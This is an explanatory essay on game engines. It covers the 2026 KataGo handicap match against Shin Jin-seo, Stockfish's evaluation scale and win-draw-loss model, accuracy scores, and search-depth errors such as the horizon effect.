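Championships can't run that long, because they give engines more time per move. They also have to limit draws, since two engines of this strength would draw almost every game from the normal starting position. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known event, therefore start games from unbalanced openings, in which one side is already close to losing. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, with colours reversed, so neither benefits from the imbalance. An engine gains a point on its rival by winning with the better side and drawing with the worse one.

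The choice of openings can still affect the ranking. DeepMind tried to rule this out for AlphaZero with further matches. These started from common human openings and from the championship's 2016 openings, and AlphaZero also played a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won every match. In the main match it scored 574½ out of 1,000, a lead of about 52 Elo points. That is a clear result over so many games, though the weaker engine still took more than 42 per cent of the points.

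### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Professionals still play engines with a handicap, usually in casual games. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about nine in ten online games against professionals when it gives them a two-stone handicap. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played KataGo in Seoul with the same handicap for substantial prize money and won two games out of three.

With a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White receives half a point instead of the usual compensation of about seven. Together, these changes give Black an advantage of around 18 points. Shin asked for two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", and he thought three would make him the favourite. Son also reports, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, that Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead.

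The conditions favoured Shin in other ways too. He had five hours for each game, plus one 30-second overtime period. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and no overall limit. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a type first sold in 2020, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that it could search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these variations are comparable with the simulations behind AlphaGo's teaching tool, each number in the tool came from a search nearly 400 times as large.

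KataGo also has a setting for handicap games that makes it play more aggressively, as if it could search further than its opponent. Morse understood that the organisers had turned this setting down. Without it, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, so it tends to avoid risky moves that such an opponent would refute.

#### Game 1, 17 July

The handicap gave Shin an estimated winning chance of about 99 per cent and a score lead of about 18.5 points before KataGo had played a move. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his winning chance briefly passed 99 per cent during the game, but he had started at about that level.

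On its second move KataGo approached Shin's corner from an unusual distance. Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said while commentating that he had never seen the move. Shin thought afterwards that it might have been a mistake of about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless. He played quietly and stayed ahead until the middle of the game.

Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용* traces Shin's loss to two moves. His mistake at move 90 made the game roughly even. Shin sensed this and at move 102 tried to surround a large white group in the centre. The group escaped, and KataGo took the lead for the first time. It then captured five black stones in the lower right corner. Shin resigned after move 245, when he was 28.8 points behind, about 47 points worse than where he started.

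The 99 per cent estimate was a poor guide to Shin's chances. An engine learns to make such estimates by playing against itself, so the figure is the estimated chance that a player as strong as the engine would win with the black stones. If Morse is right about FineArt, professionals win only about one game in ten from this start. Shin had not beaten a comparable engine with two stones even in practice, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

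#### Games 2 and 3, 19 and 21 July

In the second game, Shin chose one of the longest known opening sequences, which engines had made popular. The two sides played 53 moves in about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. Morse points out that the engine does not account for an opponent who has memorised a sequence, so it would have predicted that these complications would be hard for Black. Shin knew the answers from studying with KataGo.

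At move 160 he cut KataGo's stones apart in the centre and started the kind of fight he had planned to avoid. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89 per cent at one point, but he kept the lead and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

He began the third game by abandoning a line that had worked well for him in preparation. He spent 2 minutes 25 seconds on his first move, and later explained that he had wanted to try a new path that KataGo probably knew and he did not. The game stayed quiet, and he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* puts his chance of winning at 99 per cent throughout, whereas The Korea Times reports that it never fell below 95 per cent.

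Morse called the margin absurd, since professionals who beat FineArt at two stones usually win by a point or two. He thinks Shin deliberately gave up some of the seven points he lost, to keep the position simple. But Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

His caution is reasonable. A player with a 10 per cent chance in each game would win at least two out of three only 2.8 per cent of the time, so Shin was probably doing better than the professionals who play FineArt. But the result is compatible with any true chance between about 14 and 98 per cent (a 90 per cent confidence interval). It also applies only to KataGo as the organisers set it up. The sponsors have talked of turning on the handicap setting next year and letting the engine calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo is also stronger when a professional leaves it running on one position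 for an hour than it was against Shin.

### From a winning record to a single verdict

The match results justify using an engine rather than an expert as the usual judge. AlphaGo could not have won 60 games in a row unless its moves were, on the whole, much better than the professionals'. When KataGo's evaluation of a move differs from a commentator's, and nothing else is known, KataGo's is more likely to be right.

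But an engine can have an excellent record and still be wrong about the move in question. AlphaZero lost six games to Stockfish, a weaker engine. Unless the starting position is lost for one side, which hardly anyone believes, AlphaZero made at least one losing mistake in each of those games. An engine can also be worse than its rival in one type of position and still have better match results because it gains more elsewhere.

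Professionals sometimes find such errors themselves. According to Morse, Shin has pointed out moves in commentaries on his world championship games that KataGo recommended but he believes are wrong. Morse thinks a player who knows what to look for can find mistakes in KataGo without much difficulty. KataGo's overall record can't settle these disagreements, so someone has to examine the position, usually with a longer search.

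Match results also test an engine's moves but barely test its numerical evaluations. Suppose a programmer doubled every evaluation in a simple chess engine that always plays the move with the highest one. An evaluation of +0.5 would become +1, and −1 would become −2, but the positions would stay in the same order. The engine would play the same moves, so its match results and rating would not change, but it would show each advantage as twice as large.

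## Reading the number an engine gives

On 1 September 2026, Stockfish's developers raised the evaluations the engine displays by more than a quarter without changing the moves it plays. A position that had shown +0.78 now showed about +1.00. Anyone reading an evaluation therefore needs to know what the unit stands for and whose games it describes.

### From pawns to winning chances

For decades, chess engines measured advantage in pawns. Programmers gave each piece a value, usually 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The engine added up the values of each side's pieces and made smaller adjustments for factors such as king safety. Engines count in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which most displays convert to pawns. An evaluation of 150 centipawns, shown as +1.50, meant that White's advantage was worth about an extra pawn and a half.

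How often such an advantage wins is a separate question, and Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan put numbers on it in 2007. According to *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, they took 405,460 games between computers and recorded the material and the eventual result whenever five half-moves had passed without a capture. This kept out most positions from the middle of an exchange. The results roughly followed

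expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−P/4))

where P is the advantage in pawns. One extra pawn gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and three give 85 per cent. Setting this beside the Elo formula shows that each extra pawn is worth about 100 rating points.

A pawn is an awkward unit because its effect on the result depends on how many pawns ahead or behind a player already is. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* points out that a player who is one pawn down can usually hold the position, that being two down usually loses, and that being 11 down instead of 10 makes no difference.

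Stockfish's scores were no longer strictly measured in pawns after 2020, when a neural network took over much of the evaluation. The engine still divided its internal score by the old value of a pawn, but the network's output was not tied to that value, and the displayed numbers drifted upwards. Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish developer, measured the drift in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022). In June 2020 Stockfish needed an evaluation of +1.13 to have an even chance of beating itself, and by July 2022 it needed +1.67.

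To remedy this, VandeVondele defined the unit by game results. Since November 2022, +1.00 has meant that Stockfish has a 50 per cent chance of winning from the position against a copy of itself when each side has one minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Chess players still call the unit a pawn, although the announcement of Stockfish 15.1, the first release to use the new definition, says that +1 is no longer tied to the value of a pawn.

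An evaluation close to 200 means that Stockfish has found a proven win, whereas +5.00 is still an estimate. Stockfish shows these values when its search has reached a position that a tablebase lists as won, and it subtracts a hundredth from 200 for each half-move needed to get there. According to Stockfish's documentation, 199.50 means that the engine has found a forced way to reach such a position in 25 moves.

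### Stockfish's model of wins, draws and losses

Stockfish converts an evaluation x into probabilities with two numbers, a and b:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x)/b))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + exp((a + x)/b))

P(draw) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)

The number a is the evaluation at which the chance of winning is one half, because the exponent is then zero. The number b controls how quickly the chance rises around that point, and a small b makes the curve steep. Replacing x with −x in the formula gives the chance of losing, since an advantage for one side is an equal disadvantage for the other.

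The developers occasionally refit a and b to new games. The latest refit, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), used 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games between nearly equal versions of Stockfish. On the engine's internal scale, a was 304 and b was 61. Dividing both by a converts them to the displayed units, in which a is 1 and b is about 0.199.

At 0.00, the exponent for a win is 1/0.199, or about 5.02, and exp(5.02) is about 151. The chance of a win is therefore 1/152, or 0.7 per cent. A loss is equally likely, so the other 98.7 per cent of games are draws. At +1.00, the engine wins half its games, draws nearly all the rest and loses about one in 20,000. At +1.50, it wins about 92 per cent.

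Most of the change in the chance of winning happens within one "pawn". The chance is under 8 per cent at +0.50 and over 92 per cent at +1.50, so +1.00 marks the region where draws turn into wins. With perfect play, each position in that region has one fixed result. The 50 per cent chance at +1.00 reflects uncertainty about that result, because some positions with this evaluation are wins and others are draws, and the evaluation alone doesn't show which.

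These figures are for a board with 58 units of material, counting both sides' pieces at their usual values. A full board has 78, so an exchange of queens and one pawn each would leave 58. The fitted a and b change as pieces come off. The internal score needed for an even chance of winning rises from 283 with all the pieces on the board to about 319 with 30 units left. Over the same range, the share of draws at 0.00 rises from about 96 per cent to 99 per cent. The first version of the model, in July 2020, already made a similar adjustment. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) reproduces the developers' statement that +1 is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame.

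In September 2026, the developers replaced January's value of a, 385, with one fitted to versions of Stockfish made between 19 and 29 August. In those versions, an internal score of 304 gave an even chance of winning, but the display still divided by 385 and so showed only about +0.78. A displayed +1.00 corresponded to about +1.27 on the new scale, which wins about 79 per cent of the time.

An old "+1.00" therefore meant an even chance of winning if it came from a version that the January fit described well, but a chance of almost four in five if it came from a version of late August. Multiplying every old evaluation by 1.27 would correct the August numbers but make the January ones wrong.

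### The same number in games between people

None of these probabilities applies to a game between two people, who let far more advantages slip than Stockfish does. The chess website Lichess uses a separate curve for them, which it based on games between players rated 2300 on its own scale:

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c))

Here c is Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns. Lichess writes the formula in a longer form that gives the same values. An advantage of +1.00 gives a Win% of 59 per cent, and +3.00 gives 75 per cent. Win% is an expected score, despite its name, and counts a draw as half a win, so it is 50 per cent at 0.00.

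Grandmasters convert advantages more reliably. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* analysed about 4,500 recent games at slow time controls and kept those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the two were less than 50 points apart. The best-fitting curve of Lichess's type had a constant about twice as large, 0.007545, which gives an expected score of 68 per cent at +1.00. This curve overestimated scores from about +3.00 upwards, because even grandmasters sometimes spoil winning positions. An arctangent curve, which approaches 100 per cent more slowly, fitted the results better there but slightly underestimated them.

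The table gives the expected score for the side with the advantage.

| Evaluation | Stockfish against itself | Grandmasters, slow games | Players rated 2300 on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 96% | 76% | 63% |
| +3.00 | nearly 100% | 91% (too high) | 75% |

An advantage of half a pawn is worth less to Stockfish than to a grandmaster, because Stockfish's opponent nearly always holds the draw. An advantage of +1.50 is worth much more to Stockfish. A grandmaster who sees +1.50 after the game and concludes that the win was a formality is applying figures from engine games to a human game. The comparison is approximate because the three curves use evaluations from different versions of Stockfish. Lichess's percentages will also drift if the constant in its formula stays the same, because a position that used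 to show +1.00 and 59 per cent would show +1.27 and 61 per cent on the new scale.

An engine and a person can score differently from equally good positions even when their ratings match. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of occasional cheating, compared the scores of an engine playing at a rating of 1500 and Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 from positions with the same expected result. The people made less of their advantages, so the study subtracts 0.08 points per game from its engine results to estimate human play more realistically. Both the engine and the people converted an advantage more often when it arose later in the game.

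### Leela's three probabilities and KataGo's two numbers

An expected score of 50 per cent can describe a position where nearly every game ends in a draw, or one where each side wins half the time. Leela's networks gave only the expected score until 2019. LCZero reports that all networks since July of that year have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

Two drawn games between Leela and Stockfish, from the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, show what the extra information adds. In game 53, Stockfish displayed 0.00 from move 22 onwards, while Leela put the chance of a draw below one half until about move 50 and gave both sides good winning chances. In game 71, Leela rated a draw almost certain from early on, and a long, dull game followed. A spectator choosing which game to watch would have learned more from Leela. But game 53 ended in a draw, and one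 game can't show which engine's estimate was better.

Leela's probabilities also reflect the kind of games it trained on. Those games include some deliberately random moves, which expose the network to a wider range of positions, and some of these moves are blunders that change the result. Lc0 (2023), a post about a new version of the engine, describes several attempts to make the probabilities more realistic, including a correction for these blunders. Even so, strong networks of that time gave the starting position about a 58 per cent chance of a draw, although top engines draw almost every game that starts from it.

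The new version of Leela lets users enter the two players' ratings and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. For longer games, the developers suggest adding 50 rating points for each doubling of thinking time. They warn that the setting does not weaken the search, which still finds combinations that players of that rating would miss. If the only winning line depends on such a combination, Leela will overstate the chances of the player who has to find it.

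Go engines need only one probability, the win rate, because the half point in White's compensation rules out draws. KataGo also reports a score lead, the number of points the leading side could give up before the game became even.

The relation between score lead and win rate changes during the game. Suppose, for illustration, that the final margin varies around the current lead in a bell curve. Early in the game, if the standard deviation is about 8 points, a lead of 18.5 points gives a win rate of 99 per cent. Near the end, when few points remain in dispute, the standard deviation might be 1 point, and a lead of 2.3 points gives the same win rate. A player with a large handicap can therefore lose a point or two at a time while the win rate hardly changes, until a small final mistake appears to lose the game by itself. The score lead would have shown the decline from the beginning. Shin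 Jin-seo's first game against KataGo in July, which he lost after starting at 99 per cent, is easier to understand from the score.

The score lead also has a weakness, because winning by half a point is as good as winning by twenty. A player who gives up two points to remove the last risk of losing has made no mistake, but the score lead falls. KataGo itself maximises a combination of winning chances and score, which its author, David Wu, calls utility. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, posting as lightvector, said he would keep an older score estimate for this internal calculation even after the display changed, because replacing it might break the mathematics.

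### How well calibrated the numbers are

Probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Stockfish's developers calibrate the engine's probabilities by fitting them to game results. lynx-chess' *WDL model*, a copy of their fitting tool, describes a program that counts how often each combination of evaluation, material, move number and eventual result occurs. In its sample data, for example, the combination of move one, full material, an evaluation of 35 centipawns and an eventual draw occurs 668,132 times. A second program then finds the values of a and b that best match the counts.

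Good agreement with those games is therefore expected. A test needs games that were not used in the fit, and the change of September 2026 amounts to one. The January fit implied that a side with a displayed +1.00 would win half the time, but in the August games that side won nearly four times in five. The fit had gone out of date within eight months because the engine had changed. The developers could detect and correct this because every game ends with a result determined by the rules and they can run millions of games.

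An engine's evaluations can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong for particular kinds of position. Imagine that half the positions at +1.00 were open ones, which Stockfish always won, and half were blocked ones, which it never won. The 50 per cent would be calibrated over the whole set but wrong for every position in it. Engines do tend to overrate one kind of blocked position, the fortress, in which a side with much less material holds a draw.

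Stockfish's model corrects for the amount of material but not for features like these, and even the correction for material involves a compromise. In an earlier refit, described in Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, the developers raised the minimum material for the positions they used from 10 units to 17, because including positions with less material made the model less accurate for fuller boards.

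The fit also depends on the conditions of the games behind it, in which each side had a minute plus increments. A player who runs Stockfish on one position for an hour gets a much longer search than any in those games. The resulting evaluation should be more accurate, but the published curve doesn't give the exact chance that corresponds to it.

### What 0.00 means for human players

Readers often take 0.00 to mean that two equal players have equal chances. Park (2026) tested this on Lichess games in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Park selected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated within a tenth of a pawn of zero after a deep search. Players reached these positions 16.1 million times in October 2025.

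Raw results would have been misleading, because stronger players may prefer one side of an opening. Park estimated White's expected score in each game from the players' ratings and the time control, then measured how far the real results in each position departed from it. Because chance alone would produce some departures, Park divided the accounts at random into two groups, kept only games between members of the same group, and checked whether a position that favoured White in one group also favoured White in the other.

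Departures in the first group usually recurred in the second. Within the same opening, a departure of 10 percentage points in the first group corresponded to one of about 7 points in the second, and random measurement noise explains the difference. The departures in October also predicted those in games from June 2026. A second engine, Leela, did not help identify these positions, because it also rated 1,660 of the 1,661 as roughly equal.

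Most effects were small, typically about 2 percentage points. But 71 positions favoured the same side by at least 5 percentage points in both groups, about the effect of a 50-point rating lead. The largest effects, up to 18 percentage points, came in sharp openings such as the Englund Gambit, where one side has to find precise moves. Some quiet positions with no immediate tactics also favoured one side by 8 to 11 percentage points. In the 71 positions, players on the worse side took an average of 4.2 seconds over their next move, compared with 2.5 seconds for those on the better side, after adjustment for the time control.

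Park does not commit to one cause. A position may be harder to play for one side, or the players who choose the other side may have prepared it at home. Either would produce the same results and the same difference in thinking time. A planned experiment that assigns players to positions at random should separate the two. Three quarters of the data came from blitz games, so the effects may differ in slow tournament play.

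Players also misread 0.00 as a forecast of a draw. Stockfish draws nearly 99 per cent of its games from such positions. In Park's data, the share of draws was about 4 per cent among players rated below 1500 and 5.5 per cent among those above 1800. Elite grandmasters draw more than 70 per cent of their games, according to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess’s rating stalemate* (2026). When two club players reach a 0.00 position, one of them will almost certainly win, but they cannot tell which from the evaluation.

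Part of the reason is that the right moves can be hard to find. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) measured how hard it would be to find the moves in the engine's main line, using about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Stockfish evaluated 64 per cent of these positions as within one pawn of equality. Park notes that the hardest positions for experts mostly have evaluations near zero. For beginners and intermediate players, positions remain hard across a wide range of evaluations, so even a large advantage on the screen may be hard to use.

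### Comparing numbers from different engines

Two engines can estimate the same expected score but show different evaluations in pawns. In an example from LCZero, Leela shows +0.33, with a 39.5 per cent chance of a win, 32.4 per cent of a draw and 28.1 per cent of a loss, which gives an expected score of 55.7 per cent. On Stockfish's current curve, that score corresponds to +0.59, with an 11 per cent chance of a win and 88 per cent of a draw. Leela's percentages imply that far more games will have a winner. The evaluations in pawns don't show this, and a reader who saw only +0.33 and +0.59 would wrongly think Stockfish's estimate was the more optimistic.

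Lc0's 2023 version added a display option that follows Stockfish's convention, in which +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning. Sharing a definition makes the engines' numbers easier to compare, but each engine still estimates the chance in its own way. By coincidence, the unit is again worth about a pawn. The developers found that removing one of White's centre pawns from the starting position shifts the evaluation by roughly 1.00.

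Comparing evaluations from different versions of one engine is risky even when the definition of the evaluation stays the same. Early in 2023, a table posted in *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gave 99.4 per cent draws at 0.00 and 94.5 per cent wins at +1.50. The figures for September 2026 are 98.7 and about 92 per cent. Stockfish's documentation had predicted that draws at 0.00 would approach 100 per cent as the engine improved. Their share fell slightly instead, but this doesn't show that the engine got worse, because the developers have also changed which games they use and how they fit the curve. The safe way to compare moves is to have one version evaluate them all under the same conditions.

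### Accuracy scores

Most players see an engine's evaluations as labels such as "mistake" or "blunder" and as an accuracy score for the whole game. Websites, not Stockfish itself, calculate these from Stockfish's evaluations, and each site uses its own formula.

Lichess starts from the drop in Win% that a move causes, because the same loss in centipawns can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Going from 0.00 to −3.00 costs 25 points of Win%. Going from +10.00 to +7.00 costs under 5. The accuracy of a single move is

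Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × drop) − 3.1669

which gives 100 for no drop, 31 for the first of these moves and 81 for the second. No move can earn more than 100, since a good move only preserves chances that the position already offered. This agrees with the definition of a mistake by game-theoretic value.

To score a whole game, Lichess divides the moves into short stretches and gives more weight to those in which Win% changed a lot. It then takes the average of this result and a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly. Lichess says it tuned the method to match players' expectations of accuracy. The score is therefore a summary that players find sensible, and there is no independent standard to check it against.

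A player's accuracy score depends heavily on the kind of game. A player whose opponent blunders early can score above 95 with simple moves, and Lichess warns against treating such a score as evidence of cheating. Strong players who steer for complicated positions may score lower than weaker players in quiet ones. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* recalculated the scores for a drawn game between Matthias Blübaum and Javokhir Sindarov from the 2026 Candidates Tournament, leaving out the easy moves of its long, equal ending. White's Lichess score fell from 95.5 to 92.8. On an alternative scale, which gives the percentage of grandmaster games that were less accurate, it fell from 69.7 to 21.7.

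Researchers who use such scores as a standard of truth have to decide how to treat small errors. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) used Lichess's curve to check whether language models' chess commentary praised good moves and criticised bad ones. It left out the 60 of its 325 positions where the move lowered Win% by between 10 and 20 points, because human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, often for sound practical reasons.

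Some of the measured error also comes from the engine. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* points out that a player can play Stockfish's first choice and still see the evaluation drop. After the move, the next search starts one half-move later and may find a reply that the previous search missed. The accuracy formula then lowers the player's score because of an error in the earlier evaluation.

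## Searching deeper: verdicts that change with depth

Every search has to stop somewhere, and a strong reply may lie just beyond that point. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) called the resulting errors the horizon effect. He showed that a program can ruin a good position by choosing moves that only delay a loss until after the point where its search stops.

### Berliner's trapped bishop

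In his main example, a black pawn attacks White's bishop. The bishop has only one retreat, where a second pawn can trap it by advancing, so White will eventually lose it. Suppose a program searches three half-moves and then follows any captures to their end. In the natural line, the bishop retreats, the second pawn advances and White makes some other move. The program then follows the captures and finds that Black wins the bishop, so it looks for a better line.

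The program finds a pawn push in the centre that attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight. If Black takes the pawn instead, the bishop retreats, which uses up the three half-moves of search. Black's next move would trap the bishop, but it is a quiet pawn advance, and at this point the program examines only captures. It therefore counts the loss of one pawn and treats the bishop as safe. On its next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until they had gone from well ahead to a hopeless position.

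Chess computers still made such mistakes a decade later. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of Friedel's 1983 article, describes an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many machines of the time instead put four pawns in the way of the attacking bishop, one after another, and the bishop took them all, leading to a draw. A current engine takes a second or two to find a forced mate for Black.

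The effect can also make a program take a small gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can push a pawn at once and win a knight for it, but then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Playing two quiet bishop moves first would guarantee that the pawn becomes a queen. A search of three half-moves does not reach that far, so the program takes the knight.

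### Extending the search

The usual first remedy is a quiescence search, which continues each line until the captures are over. Some programs also follow certain checks. This prevents the crudest errors, such as stopping just after a queen has taken a defended rook, but Berliner's program already did it and still missed the quiet pawn advance. If the extra search included every quiet threat, it would grow as fast as the main search.

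Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the best-known chess program of the 1960s, added a second remedy. Whenever his program found a new best line, it searched that line two half-moves further to see whether the advantage lasted. This exposes the trick in the bishop example, because the trapping move comes next. It doesn't help against a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon could not remove the problem.

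Programs can also extend lines in which the replies are forced. Berliner gives an example in which a queen sacrifice leads to mate on the tenth move, 19 half-moves later. The best programs of the time searched about five half-moves. White's first eight moves are checks, so Black has few legal replies and a program needs little computation to follow the line. White's ninth move, however, is a quiet pawn move, so a program that had used up its normal depth and extended only checks and captures would stop just before it and miss the mate.

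### Why "depth 37" is not 37 half-moves everywhere

Modern engines search much deeper than Berliner's programs, but unevenly. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, using each round to improve the move order for the next. It drops some lines early and searches moves late in the order less deeply (late-move reduction). Maharaj and colleagues explain that the errors caused by both shortcuts would disappear in an unlimited search, because the pruning rules stop applying above a certain depth and the reductions eventually stop mattering. In a real search, a short winning line can lie beyond the horizon even when the reported depth is many times the line's length.

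Without these shortcuts, deep searches would be impossible. If each side could choose from 15 moves at every turn, a search of 37 half-moves would end in more than 10²² positions, even with perfect alpha-beta pruning. Stockfish can report depth 37 after searching about 2 × 10⁹ positions.

The shortcuts can make easy puzzles hard. Ajedrecista, a member of a computer-chess forum, composed a mate in two, which takes only three half-moves, and found that Stockfish 17 needed depth 25 to solve it on a single processor core. Stockfish 17 also took seven minutes on a puzzle discussed in the thread *Mate in 3*. Another member posted a result there from an adapted copy of the much older engine Fruit that searches every move. It found a mate in three, apparently in the same position, at depth 5 after searching 7,138 positions.

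### Plaskett's puzzle

The endgame puzzle on which Maharaj and colleagues compared Leela and Stockfish is much harder. Gijs van Breukelen of the Netherlands composed it around 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players in the press room of a Brussels tournament in 1987. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it, but the former world champion Mikhail Tal worked it out while taking a break in the park.

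White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen, but Black threatens to win the new queen with a knight. In the solution, White checks twice with a knight and once with the bishop, lets the black king take the knight, and promotes the pawn. Black still wins the queen, leaving White with only a bishop and a pawn besides the king. But the black king cannot escape, and Black can only delay mate by promoting two pawns to knights.

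The original puzzle is flawed because Black can avoid the quick mate with a better king move on the fourth turn, although White still wins. A corrected version moves one black knight to another square. The researchers tested Stockfish 14 on both versions and Leela on the corrected one. All evaluations in the table are from White's side, and Stockfish's are in the units it used before 2022.

| Engine and version | Search | Evaluation of its best move | Rank of the winning move |
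|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14, original | Depth 30, 1 min 17 s | −2.84 | Not in the top five |
| Stockfish 14, original | Depth 39, 18 min 6 s | +3.99 | First |
| Stockfish 14, corrected | Depth 37, 24 min 24 s, 1.9 billion positions | Mate in 15 | First |
| Leela, corrected | 60 million positions | −4.67 | Fourth |

At depth 30, Stockfish therefore evaluated a winning position as clearly lost. By depth 39, its score for the first knight check had risen to +3.99, while the next-best move was still at −3.16, so the reversal came entirely from that check.

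The researchers attribute the delay to the engine's shortcuts. The bishop check on move three gives away a knight when White is already short of material, and White's other moves keep more. Stockfish therefore probably places the check near the end of its list, and late-move reduction reduces the search depth of the lines that would show why it works. *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes* reports a related experiment by a forum member. Komodo had failed to solve the original puzzle in three minutes. With late-move reductions switched off, its main line began with the correct knight check at depth 7, in under a second, though not yet with a winning evaluation. This agrees with the researchers' explanation, but it is a single informal run, and finding the correct first move doesn't show that Komodo had solved the puzzle.

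Leela failed for a different reason. Its policy network gave the winning knight check a probability of 7.4 per cent and another knight move, which captures a pawn, 15.8 per cent. Of the 60 million positions searched, 92.5 per cent followed the capture and 7.4 per cent followed the check. The probabilities alone would have given the capture only about twice as many visits, but lines after the check look bad until the search reaches the mate.

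The researchers estimate that Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish in this comparison, after allowing for the different hardware. Leela may still have been close to a solution, since it had searched about 4.4 million positions after the winning move and needed 5.5 million when the researchers supplied that move. If the same share of its search had kept going to that move, a total of about 75 million positions might have been enough.

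### Newer versions

Newer versions of Stockfish reach a given quality of analysis sooner. Stockfish's developers said version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 with roughly the same quality. But newer versions have not become better at finding long forced mates. In *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, Jouni gave several engines ten seconds on each of 600 positions with forced mates in 16 to 126 moves. Version 11, the last to rely only on a handwritten evaluation, found 288, version 18 found 268, and version 19 found 243.

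Sam Moore, another member of the forum, expected this, because a forced mate depends more on calculation than on good judgement of quiet positions. Huntsman, another engine in the test, found 443 mates. Jouni reported in *Huntsman and Stockfish matetrack* that it also solved 96 per cent of the full collection of 6,554 mates. The strongest engine in ordinary games is therefore not necessarily the best judge of a suspected forced mate.

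Stockfish's developers are working on this weakness. On 10 August, they adjusted the depth at which the engine stops searching unpromising lines, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026). A change two weeks later raised the number of mates it found in the full collection from 3,202 to 3,700, searching at most a million positions for each, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026). Jouni's lower count for version 19 need not contradict this, because he used only the longest mates and limited time rather than positions.

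### Ladders and capturing races in Go

Go has forced sequences longer than most chess combinations. In a ladder, one player chases a stone that has only one liberty (an empty neighbouring point). The defender adds an adjoining stone to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the chase zigzags across the board.

Suppose White chases a black stone from the lower left of the board towards the upper right. Each diagonal step takes four half-moves, so the full ladder lasts more than 50. White captures the whole chain at the edge if the path is clear, but if a black stone already stands in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving White with a string of weak stones. After 30 half-moves, the stones around the chase may be identical in both cases, so a search that stops there depends on its evaluation to account for the effect of one distant stone. Human players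 learn to trace the diagonal by eye, since each step repeats the last.

Capturing races raise a similar difficulty. Two neighbouring groups can each survive only by capturing the other, so both players fill the opposing group's liberties. If each group has ten liberties and they share none, whoever moves first wins after 19 half-moves. One extra liberty for the other side reverses the result. People can work out the winner by counting liberties, but a search that stops after 12 half-moves ends with both groups still on the board. The losing side can also postpone the capture by making threats elsewhere that need an answer, much as White postponed the loss of the bishop in Berliner's position. AlphaGo's pointless threats in game 4, after its estimate finally fell at move 87, look like the same behaviour.

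### Using depth as a test

A player who doubts an evaluation can let the search run and see whether the number settles. Klein gives an example with no mate or win of material, from a 1927 game played by the future world champion Max Euwe. Stockfish 12 first ranks a knight move highest, but as it searches deeper it switches to a central pawn advance and finds a significant advantage for White.

The extra search has to be large. In the original version of Plaskett's puzzle, reaching depth 39 took 14 times as long as reaching depth 30, so each doubling of the time added only two or three half-moves. The second half of a ten-minute analysis is just one doubling, so an evaluation that stays the same throughout it has passed only a weak test. Comparing evaluations after one million, ten million and a hundred million positions makes more sense than watching the depth rise by one.

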